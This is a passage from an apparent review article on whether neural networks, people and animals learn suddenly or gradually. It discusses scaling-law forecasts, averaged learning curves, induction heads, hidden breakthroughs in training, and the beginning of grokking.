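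There is also evidence that simple forecasts fail more often than they work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. The straight-line relationship that some researchers had reported after a suitable transformation was a close fit in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend.

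The other 61% may still be predictable. Snell's team made fairly good forecasts with a bent line, which would fail a test of straightness. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who extrapolates a straight line from a few small models, because those models alone may not show whether the line will continue.

Forecasting from smaller models seems to depend heavily on keeping the training data the same. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper on small-scale experiments cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which pretraining loss tracked ability across changes in size, design and even tokens, as long as the training data didn't change. Hu's and Snell's experiments largely met this condition because each compared models from one series or family, but AI companies change their data often.

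### OpenAI's loss since 2022

In November 2026, Pachocki published figures that give a rare view of how loss and ability have moved together in leading models. OpenAI measured the loss of all 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the weblog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, points out that loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and dropped a lot from GPT-5.3 onwards.

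The same post quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but that phrase is too broad for a developer to know what to test for.

Cotra and Denain's analysis for the evaluation group METR found that loss had begun to fall seven times as fast, which is a change of slope rather than a jump. In a jump, the loss would drop suddenly and then carry on falling at its old rate. METR's estimate uses two straight lines that meet in February 2026, so the loss has no sudden drop there but falls faster from then on. At the new rate, it falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

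With so few models, it is hard to tell whether the faster rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by applying two years of ordinary research at once, along with computing power it had not been using. On this account, the 2026 improvement was closer to a one-off drop in loss spread over several releases, and the loss should soon fall more slowly again.

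The size of the change is also uncertain. METR now estimates it as a factor of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

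Techkoll reports that two broad measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, show no similar break. This reverses the usual account of emergence, in which the loss falls smoothly and the scores jump. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for example to reason before answering. Improvement in this skill can raise scores while the loss barely changes.

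OpenAI's earlier models fit that explanation. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. On the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, progress followed a single straight line.

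### More computation or better methods?

Each new OpenAI model may combine more computation with better methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by holding computation fixed. They combined model designs and training texts from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models for each combination using at most 10¹⁹ operations, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

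Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved models as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would have, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. These gains were mostly independent, so together they matched a roughly 44-fold increase. A 2025 model could therefore have an ability that a 2019 model lacked, even if both were trained with the same amount of computation.

Those figures may not apply to large models. Patel and Han note that carefully chosen data probably matters more for small models, which have little spare capacity, and that the main value of many new designs was to make very large training runs possible. Some methods also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that saves only about a tenth of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ operations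 but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Because the gain depends on both the method and the scale, a developer who tried the design only on small models would see little benefit, and a forecast based on those models would be too low.

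## What do averaged learning curves hide in humans and animals?

Comparing small models with large ones can't show whether a single learner improves gradually or suddenly. Psychologists have studied that question in people and animals for more than a century. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes work from 1899 on telegraph operators learning their code. The operators went through plateaus, when they seemed to make no progress while moving from handling letters to handling words, and then phrases.

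One person's results are noisy, so researchers usually average over many learners. The average tends to rise smoothly, and many psychologists took this as a sign that learning itself is gradual.

### Five sudden learners and a smooth average

In the 1950s, the psychologists Hayes and Estes warned against this inference. Suppose five people are learning to sort pictures into two categories. Each of them guesses, and so gets 50% right, until they suddenly work out the rule and get everything right:

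| Trials | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Person E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 11–20 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 21–30 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 31–40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 41–50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 51–60 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average climbs steadily by 10 points every ten trials, but nobody ever performs at 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. Five people who all improved steadily could produce the same averages in the last column. Estes concluded that an average generally can't reveal the shape of the individual curves, and Hayes called such averages "quite irrelevant to basic problems of learning theory". The training runs of Zhao and colleagues suggest that averages can mislead in a similar way for networks.

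In *Revisiting Hebb*, Musfeld and Oberauer (2026) simulated one group in which everyone improved a little with each repetition, and another in which everyone learned within a single repetition, but at different times. The average learning curves of the two groups were almost identical.

### Lining learners up at the moment of mastery

Hayes's solution was the backward learning curve. The researcher chooses a criterion for mastery, finds when each learner reached it, and averages the scores backwards and forwards from that point instead of from the start of the experiment. For the five people in the table, this gives 50% at every point before mastery and 100% at every point after it, which matches each person's performance.

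However, this method can create a jump where there was none. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, divided their experiments into blocks of six trials and set the criterion at five correct answers out of six, sustained over many blocks. The block just before mastery must contain at least two mistakes, or mastery would have begun earlier, and each block after it can contain at most one.

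If someone's true accuracy is 90% throughout the experiment, they learn nothing during it, but their backward curve will still show a jump. Sooner or later they will have an unlucky block, followed by a long run of good ones. On average, they will score 64% in the last bad block and 93% in the blocks after it. This 29-point jump comes entirely from how the researcher chose the blocks.

The artefact is much smaller for a person who starts by guessing. A guesser gets five or six answers right in only 11% of blocks, so leaving those blocks out lowers the average score from 50% to about 46%. A jump from near chance to near perfection is therefore more convincing than one from a fairly good score.

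### People who discover a rule

Smith and Ell applied the method to two experiments in which people had to discover a rule for sorting images. In one, people sorted striped patterns that varied in bar width and angle. Average accuracy rose from 56% before mastery to 97% after it, with 40 points of the rise between two consecutive blocks. In the other, people sorted rectangles that varied in size and in the density of the bright dots inside them, and got feedback only at the end of each block. Average accuracy rose from 55% to 96%, with 38 points of the rise between two consecutive blocks.

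To check for the artefact, the researchers simulated 676 kinds of learner 10,000 times each, with known true accuracies before and after mastery. Simulated learners who scored about 55% before mastery had a true accuracy of about 56%, and those who scored 96% afterwards had a true accuracy near 96%. So nearly all of the rise in the human data was real, and it took roughly six trials.

This is strong evidence that people can start applying a rule suddenly, but weaker evidence that they made no progress beforehand. Someone who tries rules one at a time and rejects the wrong ones is getting closer to the answer, but still scores about 50% until they reach the right one. Smith and Ell also accept that learning is gradual in many other tasks, so their result is about discovering rules and may not apply to learning in general.

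### Memory and long practice

Musfeld and Oberauer studied a task in which people see a series of lists and recall each one immediately. The experimenter keeps repeating one of the lists without telling them. Average recall of that list improves a little with each repetition, which psychologists have usually attributed to a memory that slowly grows stronger.

The researchers analysed two experiments with about 300 people each. One repeated an arrangement of six coloured squares 30 times, and the other repeated a sequence of nine consonants 20 times. They estimated when each person began to learn and how fast they then improved, and separated out people who never learned. People typically started learning late and then improved faster than the averaged curve suggested.

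People who never learn also make an average look more gradual. If half the participants stay at 40% and the other half rise from 40% to 80%, the average rises by only 20 points. But people can learn faster than the average does and still need several repetitions, so these results don't show that people learned the list in one step.

In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 learning curves from people who practised over months on Lumosity, a brain-training website. Each curve had 500 scores from one person on one game. In one game, players had 45 seconds to say whether each symbol matched the one before, for as many symbols as they could.

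The average curve for each game fitted a single power law almost perfectly, with large gains at first and smaller ones later, but the individual curves usually didn't fit one. When the researchers let each curve consist of several power laws joined end to end, two or three pieces most often gave the best fit. They suggest that people improve smoothly with one strategy and then switch to another that is better in the long run.

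These switches were rarely sudden jumps in performance. In 78% of them, the score first dropped, though in more than 80% the new piece overtook the old one within 50 games. A single smooth curve explained 86% of the variation that wasn't random noise, and allowing several pieces raised this to 91%. So most of the improvement was gradual even in individuals.

The number of pieces in any one curve is also uncertain. When the researchers tested their method on simulated curves, it wrongly split 18% of one-piece curves and missed the breaks in 22% of curves with more pieces. It got the exact number of pieces wrong more than half the time. The researchers also inferred the switches in strategy from the scores, without observing what strategies people used.

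Novikov shows mathematically why a curve's shape is a poor guide to its cause. A power law can arise because learners differ from one another, because parts of a single learner's error shrink at different speeds, or because some situations to be learned are rare. Studying individual learners rules out only the first explanation. A single network's loss still averages over many skills.

### Do animals learn in steps?

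In *The Learning Curve* (2004), Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued that animals, too, learn more suddenly than averages suggest. They surveyed experiments in which animals learned that a signal predicts something important, such as food. In their view, an animal gathers evidence about the signal and starts to respond once the evidence passes a threshold, so responding should jump from almost nothing to its full level.

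They used two methods to look for such jumps in individual animals. The first was to fit a Weibull function, a curve that can be either gradual or steep:

R(t) = A × (1 − e^(−(t/L)^s))

Here R(t) is the amount of responding on trial t, A is its final level, L determines when responding rises, and s determines how steeply. With L = 100, responding goes from 10% to 90% of its final level in about 220 trials if s is 1, 29 if s is 10, and 3 if s is 100. The second method was a program that searches each animal's record for the point where its rate of responding changed most clearly.

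Gallistel and his co-authors found that responding usually appeared more abruptly than theories of gradual learning predict. In pigeons that learned to peck a key, they found little or no relationship between how late a bird started and how steeply its responding then rose.

Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, used the same methods on rats and reached the opposite conclusion. A light or sound came on for 30 seconds, and then a food pellet dropped into a tray. Over 360 trials, Harris counted how often each rat put its head into the tray during the signal, compared with just before it. In the 22 rats analysed, responding took an average of 129 trials to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level, with a range of 7 to 357. A few rats may have learned suddenly, but most did not. Harris also cites Kehoe and colleagues (2008), who found that an eyelid response grew continuously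 in individual rabbits.

When Harris lined the rats up at the points the program had found, their average responding jumped from one trial to the next. But the program tends to choose a trial where responding happened to be low just before one where it happened to be high. To test this, Harris simulated 22 rats that learned smoothly, with random variation in their responses, and the program produced the same jump. A jump in real animals is therefore poor evidence of sudden learning, though this doesn't rule out the steep curves that Gallistel's team found with the Weibull function.

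Human learning can be just as mixed. Glautier (2013), in *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)*, asked 61 people in one experiment and 144 in another to predict which playing cards would win. Some found the pattern almost at once, some found it after several trials and some improved slowly. Many people's predictions also went up and down from one trial to the next, even after they seemed to have learned the pattern.

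Glautier argues that gradual learning could still explain these curves if people also respond to what happened on the previous trial. Adding a memory of that trial to a standard model of gradual learning improved the fit for 70% of people in the first experiment and 62% in the second. But the typical error, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.7 in the first experiment and from 2.6 to 2.4 in the second. The new model includes the old one as a special case, so at its best settings it should never fit worse. It fit worse for about a third of people, which suggests that the search for the best settings often failed.

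### Behaviour and knowledge can change at different speeds

Even a perfect record of one animal's behaviour may not show how its knowledge grew. Harris found that a model of gradual learning with a response threshold fitted the rats' behaviour as well as the Weibull function did. In this model, an association grows by a fixed fraction of the gap between its current strength and its maximum, and the rat responds only once the association is strong enough.

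Suppose the association closes 2% of the remaining gap to full strength on each trial, and the rat starts to respond when the association reaches half strength. The rat will not respond for the first 34 trials, even though the association grows fastest at the very beginning. Responding will then take about 114 more trials to reach 90% of its final level. A rat that starts responding late may therefore have been learning since the first trial.

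Harris also tested the threshold by training 17 other rats with two signals. Food always followed one signal but followed the other only a third of the time. If the threshold depends on the rat and not on the signal, the same value should work for both signals. It did, and the simpler description with a shared threshold outperformed separate Weibull functions once Harris allowed for the number of adjustable values in each.

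Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that animals can also learn quickly but show it slowly. They describe experiments in which mice had to lick after one tone to get water and hold back after another. On most trials, the mice seemed to learn the difference slowly, but on occasional trials when no water was available, they told the tones apart much better, even early in training. The mice seem to have known the rule while still licking at the wrong tone, perhaps because they were thirsty or exploring. Rats and ferrets gave similar results.

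Both arguments could be right in different experiments. A threshold can hide gradual learning until a response appears, and thirst or curiosity can make rapid learning look slow. To tell these cases apart, researchers need another measure of what the animal knows, such as the trials without water.

### Can small steps produce a sudden switch?

Smith and Ell also argue that models trained by gradient descent, the small-step method used for neural networks, can't reproduce the sudden improvement they saw in human learners. They write, "Humans descend no gradient in rule-based tasks." If they are right, this is an important difference between networks and people.

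They tested two models of human learning. ALCOVE sorts a new item by comparing it with remembered ones, while the part of COVIS they used learns a rule with an adjustable cut-off. They tried 8,960 settings of ALCOVE and 23,040 of COVIS. To avoid the artefact, they froze each model's learning just before and just after mastery and measured its true accuracy at both points. True accuracy changed little between the two. With the settings that best fitted the human data, ALCOVE was already more than 90% accurate in the block before its apparent leap.

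This shows only that two particular models fail, not that gradient descent can't produce sudden changes. Smith and Ell accept that newer models might do better, and that COVIS might produce leaps in tasks where each feature has only two values.

Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) provide a counterexample in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*. They gave 99 people a task and 99 small networks a simplified version of it. People saw a cloud of coloured, moving dots and had to press one of two keys. At first, only the direction of motion determined the right key, and on the hardest trials so few dots moved together that people were right only about 60% of the time. Later, without announcement, the colour of the dots began to predict the right key as well, so anyone who noticed could get the hard trials right.

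To identify sudden switches, the researchers compared the steepness of each person's improvement with that of 20 people for whom colour never became useful. They counted a switch as sudden if it was steeper than anything in this control group. They used the same procedure for the networks, with 99 control networks. The results were similar:

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Learners with a sudden switch | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
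| Accuracy on the hardest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just after the switch | 83% | 86% |
| Average delay after colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |

The accuracies are for the 50 trials on either side of the switch. Of the 49 people with a sudden switch, 39 later reported using colour.

### How the networks did it

Each network had two inputs, one for motion and one for colour. It multiplied each input by two adjustable numbers, a weight and a gate, and added the results:

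output = (motion gate × motion weight × motion) + (colour gate × colour weight × colour) + noise

A positive output meant one answer and a negative output meant the other. Training reduced the sum of the error and a penalty proportional to the size of the gates. This penalty, a form of regularisation, pushes a gate towards zero unless its input is useful.

The product of two gradually changing numbers can change rapidly. If a weight and a gate each grow from 0.01 to 0.1, their product rises by only about 0.01. If each then grows from 0.1 to 1, the product rises by 0.99. The weight and gate also speed up each other's growth, because the larger one is, the more training changes the other.

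Before colour became useful, the penalty kept the colour gate near zero. Random noise in training still changed the colour weight, but this did not affect the answers because the gate was closed. Löwe and colleagues call the result "silent knowledge". The term overstates what was learned, since the weight had grown by chance before there was anything to learn about colour.

Once colour became useful, the size of this weight strongly affected whether the gate could open. The colour input had a typical size of 0.22. If the output is 0.7 too low, the error pushes the gate open with a strength of 0.7 × 0.22 × the weight, while the penalty pushes it closed with a strength of 0.07. In networks that later switched suddenly, the average weight was 1.2, which gives an opening push of 0.18. In the others it was 0.4, which gives a push of 0.06, too weak to open the gate.

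The researchers tested this explanation by giving a new set of 99 networks the average weights of those that had switched. The share with a sudden switch rose from 46% to 71%. No network switched suddenly without noise in training, and all of them did with enough noise. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later. With a penalty based on the square of each gate instead, improvements could still be abrupt, but the networks no longer varied as people did in whether and when they switched.

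These experiments refute the claim that gradient descent can only improve behaviour gradually, but they are weaker evidence that people learn in the same way. The researchers matched each network to a person's accuracy on the motion task and chose a learning rate that gave a similar average speed. The share of sudden switches can range from none to all depending on the noise, so the close match between 46 and 49 means little. In a larger network with a hidden layer of 48 units, only 18 of 99 runs switched suddenly.

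Löwe's task also differs from Smith and Ell's. Löwe's participants already had a strategy that worked on easy trials and hadn't been asked to look for a better one, whereas Smith and Ell's participants started by guessing and were trying to find a rule. No one has shown that these small networks would go from 55% to 96% within a few trials on Smith and Ell's task. But the networks' sudden switches did have causes that built up beforehand, and someone who measured the colour weights could have picked out the networks most likely to switch before their answers gave any sign of it.

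## Can a smooth training curve hide many sudden gains?

An average over many people can hide the moment when each of them learned. A network's loss is also an average, so it could hide sudden gains even within a single training run. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network acquires each skill all at once, and that the loss falls smoothly only because there are so many skills.

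### How many small steps make a power law

Michaud's team assume in their model that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns skills in order of how often they help to predict text. They also assume that this frequency follows a power law, so a few skills help constantly while most help very rarely. They call the skills quanta, and a quantum can be anything from a single fact to a method for adding numbers.

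Let pₖ be the share of tokens on which the kth most useful skill helps:

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ

where α is a positive constant and ζ is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose each token depends on exactly one skill, and the loss on that token is b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards. Once the network has n skills, only the tokens whose skill is still missing have the higher loss, so the average is

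L(n) = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (αζ)

which is a power law in the number of skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss above the floor a falls as the same power of size.

The results below use a = 0, b = 1 and two values of α. Michaud's team used α = 0.4 in an artificial experiment and measured α = 0.083 in real language models.

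| Skills learned | Loss if α = 0.4 | Drop from the last skill if α = 0.4 | Loss if α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.0005 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.54 |

Each skill removes its share of the loss in one step, but the thousandth step is far too small to see on a graph. With the value for language models, halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

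In the artificial experiment, researchers trained a network on 500 tasks, some far more common than others. Each task was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the total loss followed a smooth power law. This shows that many sudden gains can add up to a smooth scaling law, but the researchers had designed the data to contain separate skills.

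The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud's team measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss fell at one particular size, but on most it fell at several. The team suggest that these tokens depend on several skills. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how training on each one would change the smallest model's parameters, and found groups that matched recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The team put the uncertainty in their estimate at 0.2 or more, so this is weak support for the theory.

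The difficulty is that the model can explain almost any curve, since a sharp drop would mean one skill and a gradual decline would mean many. Michaud and colleagues accept that treating learning as smooth may be simpler. They also accept that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they did only one run per model size.

According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model also usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, though it predicts quite accurately how loss falls with model size. It assumes that a skill half as common as another takes twice as long to learn. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, assumes that each further skill takes the same time to learn, though the paper doesn't claim that this fully describes real networks either.

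Later work has built on the quantisation model anyway. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a network design that can solve extra artificial tasks has only a smooth advantage on ordinary text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a law for how model size and a limited supply of text combine. Both papers assume that skills are all-or-nothing, so neither tests that assumption.

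The idea that networks learn skills in a particular order has better support. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 simple tasks. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical. The models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late. They mostly learned tasks that combine two operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after the operations themselves. Michaud's model leaves out this dependence.

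However, the agreement held only for fixed accuracy levels, not when the researchers measured each model against its own best score. The study also provides little evidence about how sudden the gains were, because it scored answers by exact match and had only one checkpoint for roughly every 20 billion tokens.

### Induction heads

Since loss curves can't show whether skills arrive suddenly, researchers have studied the mechanisms behind particular skills. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Given A B C A B, it predicts C.

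This takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer gives each token information about the token before it, so C is marked as having come after B. At the final B, the induction head attends to C because it came after an earlier B, and raises the probability that C comes next. The mechanism works for any tokens, even in random sequences, so the network has a general rule rather than a store of common phrases.

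Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for large models is 1–2% of the way through training. In the same period, these models got much better at using earlier text, which the team measured by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there, whatever the model's size.

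In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because each earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

All this appears in the average loss as a small bump, a short stretch in which the loss falls more steeply. Even a bump is unusual, because few skills affect as much text as induction heads, which help with any text that repeats itself. A skill like arithmetic affects so few tokens that learning it would not visibly change the average.

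That the two changes happened together doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson's team changed when the heads could form. An attention head chooses tokens by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each position it can look at. The team let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key = s × (token's own key) + (1 − s) × (previous token's key)

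where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This does the job of the head in the earlier layer, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models normally never show the improvement, but with this change they did, and deeper models improved earlier than usual.

In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the benefit the models got from earlier text. The team did not run this test on their largest models and had only 15 checkpoints of each, so the evidence that induction heads explain most of the improvement is much weaker for those models.

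### Grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studies BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When "nests" is hidden in "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may draw information from "builds" and another from "ugly".

In all three runs the team trained, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, so the average loss is not always smooth. The specialised attention appeared almost all at once at the start of the drop. Soon afterwards, the model began to improve rapidly on BLiMP, a test of whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Both changes were still abrupt when measured with continuous scores.

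To test whether the ability depended on this attention, the team added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

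With the penalty applied throughout training, neither sudden change clearly appeared, and the model did worse on grammar. This is good evidence that BERT normally relies on the specialised attention, though the penalty also kept the model from attending to some of the most informative words, which could have harmed it in other ways. The model still scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have learned some grammar without the specialised attention. Rewarding that attention didn't improve grammar.

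When Chen and colleagues penalised the specialised attention briefly at the very start of training, it appeared sooner than usual, and its sudden rise was larger. The loss also improved slightly, although this advantage faded with longer training. The team thinks the specialised attention competes with another useful strategy, which the network learns better when a penalty suppresses the attention early. When the penalty lasted too long, the sudden change never came, even after the team removed the penalty.

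### Looking for gains that nobody has named

In both of these cases, researchers knew which skill to look for. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents POLCA, a method for finding sudden gains without naming the skill in advance. POLCA first computes a separate loss curve for each token. But a token may depend on several skills, so its curve can hide sudden gains too. POLCA therefore also splits each curve by direction in weight space.

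Weight space has one dimension for each parameter, and training moves the network through it. Any movement is a sum of movements along separate directions, just as a walk to the north-east is partly north and partly east. Between two checkpoints, each direction changes a token's loss by roughly

(slope of the token's loss along the direction) × (distance moved along it)

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the network moves 0.1 along one direction, where the slope is −2, and 0.2 along another, where it is +0.9. The contributions are −0.2 and +0.18. The token's loss falls by only 0.02, so the large gain along one direction hardly shows.

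There are endless ways to choose the directions. Kangaslahti's team use the ones along which the slope of the average loss changes fastest, because they expect these to matter most for learning. They then group tokens whose loss changed similarly along the same direction.

They tested the method on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. To find the tens digit of 457 + 268, the network has to add 5, 6 and the 1 carried from 7 + 8. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they could largely separate the digit positions, such as units and tens, but not the cases that involve carrying. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of tokens involved one, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. POLCA searches many directions, so it has more chances to find a pure group by luck, but one of the first two directions already gave a group with 90% carries.

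The overall loss had levelled off by step 1,000. After that, the team found breakthroughs in 36% of POLCA's groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. The 36% figure may be too high, because their formula marks the point where a curve bends most, and even a gradual curve has such a point.

The team also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Many of the groups matched grammatical patterns. Along one direction, the loss fell for phrases that rename the noun before them and rose by a smaller amount for similar-looking phrases in lists. For several groups, the loss changed suddenly along a direction while the ordinary loss curve stayed smooth.

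POLCA detects sudden changes in how the movement of a network's weights along one direction affects the loss. If movement along other directions cancels the effect, the network's answers don't improve suddenly, so POLCA is more useful for studying mechanisms than abilities. It also needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and nobody has yet shown that it works on large models.

### Sudden gains at random times

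Baherwani and colleagues looked for sudden gains in ordinary language models. They tested four skills, with one prompt each, on the 50 Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues had compared. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each model had to continue a repeated string, complete the word "attention" after it had already appeared, continue a numbered list, and say that John gave something to Mary, not to John.

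They counted a model as having a skill from the first checkpoint at which it gave the right token the highest probability. Runs of the same size reached this point at very different times, apparently at random, and some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models reached it earlier on average. This suggests one reason a skill can seem to appear at a certain size. Every Pythia model trains for the same number of steps, so a larger model is more likely to acquire the skill before training stops.

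In the plotted runs, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training. Probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, but the change may look gradual if measured at every step between the two checkpoints.

To find out what had changed, the team took attention patterns (the weights that heads give to earlier tokens) from the first checkpoint with the skill and copied them into the checkpoint before it. They first copied one head's pattern at a time, then copied the patterns of the 16 heads that had most raised the probability of the right answer all at once. With those 16 patterns, the earlier checkpoint did almost as well as the later one.

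The patterns made sense. For the repeated string, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, as in an induction circuit. For the sentence about John and Mary, a head moved most of its attention from John to Mary.

Some improvement was likely because the team had picked the heads for their effect on the same prompt. But they copied only the attention patterns and left the earlier checkpoint's parameters unchanged. That checkpoint must already have been able to do most of the task and mainly lacked attention to the right tokens. The sudden gain therefore completed an ability that had partly formed earlier.

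Experiments with artificial data support this explanation. A one-layer transformer was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on three particular input bits. Its loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops. The researchers examined one drop and found that two attention heads had just learned which three bits mattered for one output. When they pushed the heads to attend to the right bits from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately.

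In another task, each cell in a row changed according to its own state and those of its neighbours. The rule for where to look was simple, but it became harder to find as the row got longer. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it started to improve after about 100 when given the same kind of help as before. Networks with more attention heads did better on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately. This could explain why larger language models acquire skills earlier.

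All the language models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills were basic. Each skill was also tested with a single prompt. When the team tried several repeated strings on the 410-million-parameter models, a single run could learn to continue them at different times. The most important heads for any two strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% by chance, so the strings seem to share part of a mechanism. Averaging over many such prompts would show a more gradual rise than any one of them, even though they all test the same skill.

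### A sudden drop from parts that can learn smoothly

A skill can arrive suddenly even if it has several parts, although skills in Michaud's model are indivisible. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a task that requires induction. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them was useless. For a long time the network guessed between the two labels it had just seen and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

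Singh's team divided the circuit into three parts: passing on information about the previous token, finding the matching character, and copying its label to the output. They then retrained the network with some parts working perfectly from the start. The loss fell smoothly when the network had only the matching or only the copying left to learn, but the plateau and sudden drop returned when it had to learn two or three parts together.

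A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, each with a correct value of 1, and let the output be their product. Training then increases a at a rate proportional to

(1 − abc) × bc

If all three are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9, which is 90 times as fast. Each part therefore grows faster as the others get stronger. The weights and gates in the small networks of Löwe and colleagues behaved similarly.

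So the drop reflects a real change in the speed of learning, but no part has to be all or nothing. Barez and colleagues summarise the study differently, saying that many heads change gradually and their combined effect becomes sharp. The heads' effects do add up in the finished network, where the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer got about 98% right without the others, and the other seven did about as well without it. But adding heads together can't cause the drop, because a network with only one working head in that layer still showed the drop, just later.

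Using more kinds of character in the data delayed the drop by making the matching slower to learn, and using more labels delayed it by making the copying slower to learn. The team saw both delays when it trained the parts separately, which took far less time than training the whole circuit. Short experiments on the parts might therefore help researchers predict when a sudden gain will come.

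## What happens inside a network when it moves from memorising to a general rule?

Memorising couldn't help the networks in Singh's induction task. On many other tasks, a network can memorise its training examples, and sometimes it does this first and finds a general rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this delay in *Grokking* and named it after Robert Heinlein's word for understanding something deeply.

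### Filling in the blanks of a table

The team trained small transformers on tables of operations, such as division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic works like a clock, on which three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network trained on part of the table and had to fill in the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

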